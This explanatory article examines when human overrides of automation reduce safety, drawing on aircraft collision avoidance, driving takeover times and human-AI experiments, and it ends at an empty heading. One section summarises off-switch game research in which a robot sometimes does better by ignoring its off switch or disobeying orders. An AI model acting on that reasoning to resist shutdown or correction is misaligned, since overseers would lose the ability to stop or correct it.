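# When human override of automation is less safe than the automation

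## What an override is and the two ways it can fail

An override is a human action that replaces, cancels or opposes what an automatic system is doing or advising. In 1998 flight tests of an F-16 fighter that could steer itself away from the ground, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. Mark Skoog, who directed the tests, said in remarks on file at NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, that the team learned pilots would have less protection if they could always overrule the autopilot.

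That result is in tension with the usual reason for having an override. Pilots, drivers and plant operators have one as a safety measure, on the assumption that a person who steps in will leave things no worse than the machine would have. That assumption often holds, but it fails often enough, and in regular enough ways, that the terms need careful definition.

### Overrides, takeovers and modes

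Aviation regulators use "override" more narrowly. In *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US regulator, the FAA, uses it to mean acting against an autopilot function without first switching that function off. This matters because the pilot and the autopilot are then both controlling the aircraft. Suppose a pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot is holding a climb. The autopilot may respond by trimming, which means adjusting the tail to hold the nose up without any force on the controls. If it does, the aircraft pitches up hard when the pilot lets go. Conflicting actions by crew and autopilot contributed to a 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, which prompted a US study of how crews and modern flight decks work together, according to the European regulator, EASA (2006). US federal regulations (eCFR) say that an autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies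 force against it. The FAA guidance adds that the autopilot should disconnect under a significant force, which is about 25 pounds at the control column on some aircraft.

The wider sense of *override*, which also includes switching a system off or declining its advice, suits cars as well as aircraft. It overlaps with *takeover*, in which control passes from automation to a person, whether the system asks for it or the person starts it. A driver who grabs the wheel from a self-steering car is doing both. If the car asked the driver to take the wheel, that is a takeover but not an override. A pilot who ignores an automated cockpit instruction to climb is overriding the system without taking over, because the pilot was already flying.

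A *mode* is a state of an automatic system that determines how it responds to an input. Turning the same knob may set a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. The system can also change modes without anyone selecting a new one. The FAA guidance describes "mode reversion", in which the system returns to an earlier or default mode, and notes that the crew may not expect it.

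Automatic systems also differ in how much they leave to the person.

| What the machine does | Example | What an override consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | An alarm for rising terrain | Dismissing the alarm; there is no manoeuvre to oppose |
| Advises | A resolution advisory, the instruction to climb or descend that the collision avoidance system TCAS issues | Flying some other path |
| Acts unless stopped | Automatic emergency braking in a car that lets the driver cancel it | Steering, accelerating or switching the system off |
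| Acts and limits the person's inputs | Envelope protection | Whatever the limits still allow |

*Envelope protection* is flight control software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle and load. Some designs let a pilot exceed a limit by using extra force, and others do not. The important difference between the upper and lower rows of the table is what happens when the person hesitates. With a warning or an advisory, nothing happens until the person acts, but in the lower two rows the machine's action goes ahead unless the person intervenes.

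One system can pass through several rows in a few seconds. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an undated account by an Aviation Week writer who flew in the test F-16, describes two arrowheads that appear in the pilot's display about five seconds before the system intervenes. The arrowheads move together, and when they touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. By the end of the tests, the software ignored the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during this manoeuvre but let the pilot pull up harder, and the pilot could still switch the system off with a paddle on the stick. The later system also acts without pilot input and has an override function, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

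The F-16 system resembles a *safety monitor*, a simple, checkable system that monitors a complex controller and takes control when a set limit is reached. Here, the complex controller is the pilot. The system's model of the aircraft is fairly elaborate, but its rule for acting uses only one limit, the minimum height the pilot has selected.

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation in road vehicles into levels from 0 to 5, and the main difference for takeovers is between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), drivers at Levels 1 and 2 supervise continually and intervene when they see the need. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, and the person has to drive only after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Levels 4 and 5, safety does not depend on a human taking over. According to FAME's *DDT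 fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, a Level 3 occupant must be able to drive, be receptive to the car's requests and to evident failures, and become the driver on taking over. So a Level 2 driver has to find the problem, while a Level 3 occupant mostly waits for the car to report it. Emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, but a driver can still override it when it would be safer not to.

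### Why designers keep an override

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to an older paper of the same name, Strauch argued that no system can be free of possible failure, and that people therefore remain to handle faults that neither the designer nor the regulator anticipated.

Someone also has to answer for the outcome. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observed that the public will not accept dangerous systems with no person in them. The F-16 team first gave pilots a full override because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. SAE's scheme assigns roles by the system's design rather than by what the person is doing, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

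The argument from unforeseen faults is about safety, and it depends on whether people do better than the machine in situations it wasn't designed for. The argument from responsibility would hold even if they did worse. People who confuse the two tend to assume that whoever answers for the outcome can also control it, and Lisanne Bainbridge's paper is largely an attack on that assumption.

### Bainbridge's argument

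Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. These are the hard parts of the job, and automation makes the operator less able to do them.

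One problem is the loss of manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators brought a plant to a new setting with very few actions, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how far to move a control, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice after taking over. The plant starts to swing, and the operator cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault or a clumsy correction. The takeover also comes when something has probably already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

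A person overriding automation also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to step in at once doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

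Her most serious objection to relying on override is that a person cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. The choice to override then depends on human judgement, even though the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for that task.

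Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of her own, and the studies it cites have mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot on. Strauch's tribute adds a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. So the loss of skill and attention is real, but how much it matters depends on the task and the workload.

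Two smaller observations in the paper concern when people override, and neither has an obvious connection to whether the computer was wrong. At one plant, operators switched to manual during the night shift unless management was present. Bainbridge also quotes the researcher H. W. Sinaiko, who reported that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

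Bainbridge proposed modest remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on simulators, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, arguing that the profession's standard remedies of training, procedures and design can enlarge the problem they address.

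### Harmful and missed overrides

A *harmful override* leaves the situation less safe than the automation would have left it. The 0.3-second inputs in the F-16 were harmful overrides. A *missed override* is a failure to override unsafe automation in time or at all. In January 2018 a Tesla ran into a stationary fire truck on a California highway while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was in use. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* quotes the causes US investigators gave, including the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the system, and a design that let the driver disengage from driving.

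The errors are not exact opposites. If a car drifts towards a barrier and its driver swerves into a lorry, the automation was wrong, but the override may still have been harmful. Both definitions also require comparing what happened with something that did not. A test team can fly the same dive again with the pilot's hands off the stick, but after a crash an investigator has to reconstruct what the machine would have done.

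An invented example shows why it is hard to reduce both errors at once. A car steers and brakes itself on the motorway while its driver supervises, and it makes 1,000 sudden movements that startle the driver. In 950 of them, the car is avoiding something real, such as debris the driver has not seen. In the other 50, it is reacting to nothing and moving into danger. The driver cannot directly tell which is which, so they judge by how violent the movement feels.

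A driver who grabs the wheel at any sharp jolt might stop 45 of the 50 bad movements but also interrupt 190 of the 950 good ones. A driver who waits for something really violent might stop only 20 of the bad ones but interrupt just 19 of the good ones. If interrupting a good movement always leaves the car less safe, the quick driver makes 190 harmful overrides and misses 5 needed ones, while the patient driver makes 19 and misses 30. The patient driver therefore makes 171 fewer harmful overrides but misses 25 more needed ones. The quick driver is safer only if a missed override does, on average, more than about 6.8 times as much damage as a harmful one (171 ÷ 25).

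The figures are made up, but the tradeoff does not depend on them. It appears whenever good and bad actions feel alike and the driver can only choose how readily to react. Telling drivers to take over when in doubt makes them react more readily, which reduces missed overrides but increases harmful ones. A display that showed the debris could reduce both, because it would give the driver better evidence than the jolt.

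### The steps of an override

A successful override takes five steps, and the same motorway car can illustrate them.

1. **Notice.** The driver has to register that the car is doing something that needs attention. This is the step that Bainbridge's half-hour limit threatens.
2. **Understand the mode.** Braking means one thing if the car has detected an obstacle and another if it has dropped into a mode that slows it to a lower set speed. US rules require aircraft to display the autopilot's current mode and any change in it, but a display helps only a pilot who reads it.
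3. **Judge the action unsafe.** A strange movement is not necessarily a dangerous one. The driver has to estimate where the car's action will lead, and compare that with where it would go otherwise.
4. **Choose a better action.** Cancelling the machine's action is seldom enough. A driver who releases the brakes still has a car at speed and whatever lies ahead of it.
5. **Carry it out in time.** The new action needs the right force and direction, and it has to begin while it can still work.

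A lapse at the first step produces a missed override. A mistake about the mode or the danger can produce either a missed override or a harmful one, depending on which way the person is mistaken. A poor choice of action or clumsy execution tends to produce a harmful override, even when the person was right that the machine was wrong. All five steps must fit into the same few seconds, so a driver who spends longer working out what the car is doing has less time to respond.

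## The conditions under which an override adds safety

The quick driver and the patient driver on the motorway differ only in how readily they react. Whether the car should let either of them override it also depends on how often the car is wrong. A calculation with four quantities shows how much the car's error rate matters.

Call each action of the machine an event, and let

- *p* be the share of events in which the machine acts unsafely, so that harm follows unless somebody intervenes;
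- *h* be the chance that the person then prevents the harm;
- *f* be the chance that the person overrides a safe action;
- *c* be the chance that overriding a safe action causes harm.

If nobody can override the machine, harm follows in a share *p* of events. A person with an override prevents harm in a share *p* × *h* of all events and causes it in a share (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*. The override therefore adds safety when

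*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the person prevents harm in 60% of unsafe events (*h* = 0.6), overrides 5% of safe actions (*f* = 0.05), and causes harm in a tenth of those mistaken overrides (*c* = 0.1). A person who succeeded at each of the five steps of an override 90% of the time would have an *h* of about 0.6. The table shows the results for two machines over 10,000 events.

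| Unsafe actions | Harms with no override | Harms the person prevents | Harms the person causes | Harms with the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | about 50 | about 90 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 50 | about 70 |

The person behaves identically in both rows, but the override reduces harm with the worse machine and increases it with the better one. The override breaks even when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) equals *f* × *c* ÷ *h*, which here means a *p* of about 0.83%, or one unsafe action in 121. The problem is easy to miss because upgrading to the better machine still reduces harms from 90 to 70. An operator who sees that drop has no reason to suspect that harms would have fallen to 50 without the override.

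When the machine is safer, the person also has to interrupt safe actions less often for the override to add safety. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the person must interrupt fewer than about 6 safe actions in 1,000, instead of 50.

The break-even point depends heavily on *c*. A driver who takes the wheel from a lane-keeping system on an empty road risks almost nothing. If *c* is 0.001, the override adds safety as long as the machine errs more than about once in 12,000 events. A pilot who interrupts an F-16's automatic pull-up stops a manoeuvre the aircraft needs at that moment. If every such interruption did harm, the machine would have to be wrong nearly 8% of the time to justify the override. Under the same assumption in the motorway example, the patient driver's override prevents barely more harm than it causes, while the quick driver's causes far more than it prevents.

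*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, is a forerunner of this approach. It compares a person with an automatic system as detectors of failure, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses and gains from their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality includes the number of harms but not their severity. In the second row of the table, the person prevents 30 harms and causes about 50. The override would still be worthwhile if the prevented harms were on average more than about 1.7 times as bad as the caused ones. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe can therefore reasonably keep an override that increases the number of accidents, if the extra accidents are minor.

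People also override selectively. A driver who takes over mainly on quiet roads does less harm than one who takes over at random. But Sinaiko observed that people overrode a computer much more often under heavy loads, which suggests that selection can also increase harm, because a busy person is more likely to make a mistake. The four quantities can also change together. Engineers tend to fix the failures that are easiest to see, so those that remain may be hard for a person to see as well. If *h* fell from 0.6 to 0.3 as the machine improved, the break-even point would double to about 1.6%. On the other hand, people who come to trust a machine may interrupt it less, which lowers *f*.

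A person and a machine can fail for the same reason. Fog, for example, can blind both a driver and a camera. Suppose half of a car's failures happen in fog, where the driver prevents only 10% of the harm, and half in clear weather, where the driver prevents 60%. The true *h* is 0.35, but a test in clear weather would put it at 0.6. With *p* at 1%, the override would appear from that test to prevent 60 harms and cause 50, but it would actually prevent only 35.

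The machine can be the shared cause if its advice shapes what the person thinks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled an AI model's errors more closely when the model was assisting them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that the errors of AI systems that advise or audit people remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, so even an inaccurate adviser adds safety. It also treats a false alarm as a nuisance and a missed hazard as a catastrophe, which amounts to setting *c* close to zero. That is plausible for a warning that makes someone pause over a laboratory procedure, but much less so for an intervention that makes a car swerve.

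Finally, switching control carries a penalty, even if both the person and the machine are competent. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a threshold for how inclined to intervene a person must be for human intervention to be worth that penalty. In the simplest case, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the person's penalty for switching and the autonomous system's penalty for handing off. If the mental effort of stepping in is the main penalty, only a highly engaged person should step in. The analysis also gives designers an upper threshold, and a person who consistently exceeds it may be intervening too much.

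### Unresolved and induced risk

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces. Aviation engineers already have a way to measure both, which they developed for interventions by the machine.

The *risk ratio* of a collision avoidance system such as TCAS is the probability that an encounter between aircraft leads to a near mid-air collision with the system, divided by the probability in the same encounters without it. A ratio of 100% means the system makes no difference, and a lower ratio is safer. The ratio has two parts. *Unresolved risk* comes from near collisions that happen with or without the system, and *induced risk* comes from those that happen only with it.

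*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic. Without TCAS, about 310 encounters in 100,000 ended in a near collision. Simulated pilots who followed an advisory waited five seconds and then accelerated towards the advised climb or descent at 0.25 g. Those who ignored it continued as before. The last column of the table converts the ratios for version 7.1 into numbers of near collisions.

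| Both aircraft have TCAS 7.1 | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow the advisory | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% | about 5 |
| One pilot ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% | about 30 |

In this simulation, overriding the advisory made the encounter six times as dangerous. About half of the added risk came from near collisions that would not have happened without TCAS. One reason is that the aircraft coordinate their maneuvers. As Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, one aircraft's system chooses a direction and sends the other a message ruling out the same direction. If one pilot then stays on the old path, the other may climb or descend into it. Such a near collision is counted as induced by TCAS, even though it also required a pilot to ignore the advice. Induced risk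 therefore measures what changed without establishing who was at fault.

When one pilot ignored the advice, both aircraft were still far safer than if neither had carried TCAS. They were only slightly safer than if just one had carried it, for which Espindle and colleagues found a ratio of 12.29%. Katz and colleagues estimated that TCAS improved safety by a factor of about 8 with one aircraft equipped and about 62 with both equipped and responding. The factor of 62 is a best case because pilots do not always respond.

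The ratio also depends on the traffic. With an earlier model of European airspace, the ratio for one unresponsive pilot was 20.2%, about twice the US figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the gap to European aircraft climbing and descending more during encounters, which makes their future height harder to predict.

The same method works for human interventions. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulated pairs of pilots who had to spot each other through the window and steer clear. The chance of spotting another aircraft rose with its apparent size and fell with distance and haze, and pilots began to manoeuvre ten seconds after a sighting. The researchers compared each encounter with the same encounter flown without manoeuvres, and separately counted the near collisions that the pilots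 failed to prevent and those that they created. The total risk ratio ranged from 0.4% to 24%, depending largely on visibility and on how well the pilots searched. Real pilots would do worse, because the simulated pilots took their manoeuvres from an algorithm that had perfect information about the other aircraft's position and speed. Underhill and colleagues say that the model overestimates human performance.

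For an override, the corresponding ratio is the harm with the override divided by the harm without it. Using the quantities in the inequality,

risk ratio = (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* ÷ *p*

The first term is the unresolved risk and the second is the induced risk. The inequality holds exactly when they total less than 100%. In the invented example, the person rescues the same proportion of failures with both machines, so the unresolved risk is 40% for each. The induced risk is about 50% with the worse machine and about 100% with the better one, which brings the totals to about 90% and 140%. The higher total with the better machine therefore comes entirely from the induced risk.

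A common kind of simulator study has the automation fail in every trial. Such a study can measure how often people rescue the situation and how many seconds they need, but not how often they would interrupt automation that was working.

### When a machine should defer

AI safety researchers have asked when a machine serves a person better by letting that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is uncertain how much an available action is worth to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero, and the robot aims to maximise the value to the human.

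The first case is a rational human, meaning one who knows the action's value and allows it only if that value is not negative. Waiting for this human's decision is never worse than the robot's alternatives, because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. It is strictly better if the robot believes the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad.

When the human makes mistakes, a robot can do better by ignoring the off switch. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and waiting for a rational human is worth 9. If the human instead stops the bad action 60% of the time and the good one 5% of the time, waiting is worth 6.55, which is still better than acting. But if the chance of the bad outcome falls to 1% and the human's error rates stay the same, acting is worth 9.4 and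 waiting about 9.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′], a rough measure of the human's rationality, is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when Δ is positive. It has more reason to wait when it is less certain of the action's value and when the human is less erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Designers cannot solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible,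 because an underconfident robot is not very useful.

The model assumes a "noisily rational" human, who is less likely to make a mistake when the stakes are higher. This is a generous assumption for cockpits and cars, where a person may have to decide fastest when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions about the human and the normal distribution typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality. The original game has two further limits when applied to vehicles. Waiting takes no time, so an action is worth as much after the human approves it as before. The human can also only stop the robot, not redirect it to a different action.

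*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that can decline a human's orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot infers their preferences from the orders so far. If its model is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and the two robots behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human makes more mistakes, the gain from disobeying is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because each order is weaker evidence of what the human wants.

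The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, a car's model might include speed and safety but not motion sickness. When a queasy passenger keeps asking it to slow down, the car can only interpret the request as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience for now.

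This qualifies the argument from the inequality. The measured *p* is only as good as the designer's list of what counts as unsafe, so even a very low value may not justify removing the override. The formal results do not fully settle this for aircraft and cars, since they mostly concern disagreements about what the human wants. A pilot and a collision avoidance system both aim to miss the other aircraft, but they differ in their predictions of where it is going.

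### Experiments on people and AI together

Many experiments bear on whether people improve a machine's decisions when they have the final say. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

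On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both, by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The loss in the second group therefore looks much like harmful overriding, in which people lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used an AI that was 73% accurate on different tasks. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and people with the AI reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. On classifying birds, people alone scored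 81% and the combination scored 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though their analysis did not test this directly.

In most of these experiments, participants such as doctors, students and online workers chose from fixed options, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to pilots and drivers. The results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy can be a poor measure of safety, because a person who lowers it may still be worth having if they prevent a few very serious errors.

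The pattern has held for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The agents may have made errors when selecting papers or extracting numbers, and the researchers' checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

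Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured how the AI performed alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help or hinder the AI. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, not as evidence that dividing the work caused the improvement. Dividing the work requires knowing in advance where the person is better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested methods for combining human and AI judgements, but they could not reliably identify those cases.

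## How long a person takes to intervene

In fast emergencies, a person's chance of preventing harm (*h* in the inequality) depends mostly on how long they take to act. A driver who needs three seconds to act will prevent very few accidents that unfold in two, even with excellent judgement.

### The parts of the delay

The time between a hazard appearing and a vehicle slowing down has five parts. The driver has to see the hazard, recognise it as dangerous, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot. The vehicle then has to respond.

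UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, includes a model of a "competent and careful" human driver that gives times for these parts. When a car in the next lane starts to drift across, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and begins braking 0.75 seconds later. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force.

| Part of the delay | Careful driver in the UN model | Automatic emergency braking |
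|---|---|---|
| Seeing and recognising | 0.4 s | Sensors watch the road all the time, but software must work out what they have detected |
| Deciding and moving | 0.75 s | Software applies a rule, and there is no foot to move |
| Vehicle's response | 0.6 s to full braking | Much the same, since the brakes are the same |

The model driver is a benchmark for approving automated cars, so it matters whether it behaves like real drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, took 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving, in which another car cut in abruptly. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and had the model respond instead. The model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. A second model in the same regulation braked much earlier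 than people did. The test is somewhat biased against the first model, because near-crashes are by definition cases in which the person reacted in time.

A single figure for human reaction time is suspect. Traditional values for braking range from about 0.7 seconds when drivers expect to brake to about 1.5 seconds when they are surprised. These values come from experiments with a clear signal, such as a brake light coming on. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), such methods overestimate how long people take to respond when a situation develops quickly and underestimate it when one develops slowly. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who see an oncoming car in their lane and wait before responding. Some of that waiting is sensible, since the other car may return to its own side and a driver who swerves early could hit it there.

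Automated systems can also be slow to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites studies in which automated vehicles followed traffic with longer lags than human drivers. Those studies concern ordinary driving, where the vehicles are designed to respond gently, not emergency braking.

### A stopping example

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 70 m ahead, and it can brake at 8 m/s². It covers 30 m every second until braking starts, and then needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 m, to stop.

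| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 9 m | Stops after about 65 m, just short of the obstacle |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | Hits the obstacle at about 22 m/s |
| 2.72 s | The full 70 m | Hits the obstacle at 30 m/s, before braking starts |

The first row represents fast automatic braking, the second a surprised but attentive driver, and the third an average from takeover experiments. The driver in the second row brakes as hard as the machine but still hits the obstacle with more than half the car's original energy.

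At the outset, the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) is 2.3 seconds. Braking uses up 56 of the 70 m, so the *available reaction time*, the time left before an avoidance manoeuvre can no longer succeed, is only about 0.46 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds would brake too late to avoid the collision, and one who needed 2.72 seconds would have to start with about 138 m of clear road.

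The example understates every stopping distance because it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. The 0.3 seconds is also optimistic, because Wang and Zhou's model has a lag of that size for the vehicle's response alone. If the brakes took 0.6 seconds to reach full force, even the automatic system would hit the obstacle, at about 8 m/s. The UN's careful driver would hit it at about 22 m/s. At this speed, steering round the obstacle can take less distance than stopping, but the driver needs an empty lane and has to know that it is empty.

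### What takeover experiments have measured

The 2.72 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. *Takeover time* is the time from a system's request to the person's first deliberate control input, although the paper also includes studies in which the car made no request and timing began when a hazard became visible. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

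Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
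|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

People take longer to intervene when they have more time, as the first row shows, so these figures don't measure the limits of human ability. The *time budget* is the time between a system's request to take over and the moment it stops controlling the vehicle. People with a larger time budget use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their posture before taking the wheel.

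Real first takeovers may be slower than the published averages, because people get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver whose car fails once in three years gets no such practice. Nearly all of the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people may feel less need to hurry.

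Takeovers in real cars can be much faster. In a review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times may be short partly because test drivers are paid to watch for trouble.

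### Supervisors and people doing something else

A person recalled from another task generally takes longer to intervene than an attentive supervisor because they first have to put something down, look up and work out what the traffic is doing. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds for supervising drivers at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Across all levels, people holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for those who were not.

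The supervisor's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because a Level 2 car may not warn the driver when something goes wrong, which researchers call a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites one experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. In another, the car silently stopped keeping its lane, and drivers who were busy with other tasks responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more.

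People supervising automation also become less attentive. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching may be too long, since Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* reports that later versions of the experiment found a decline after just 15 minutes. According to the official EU rules for driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, drivers are likely to supervise less over time as a system gets better. A Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention can therefore be as slow to intervene as someone recalled from another task, but gets no request to take over.

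### Why an average is a poor guide

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers with no emergency. In a simulator, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system. The driving speed was 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had reason to expect them, but takeover times still ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Reading made people slower and their times more variable.

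Takeover times usually have a long tail, in which most people respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer. Suppose that nine drivers out of ten take over in 2 seconds and the tenth, who has to put away a laptop, takes 9.2. The average is 2.72 seconds. A 7-second warning would be too short for one driver in ten, even though it is more than two and a half times the average.

Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported means exclude participants who never responded. They also found that the mean and the spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver probably make the slowest responses slower too. Still, they warn that their results cannot be used to determine a safe time budget. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton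 similarly asked designers to accommodate the full range of response times.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) treats the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, although many drivers need longer. In the paper's road tests, two production cars reached the limits of their steering systems. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the shortest average in any of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies.

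### How much warning to give

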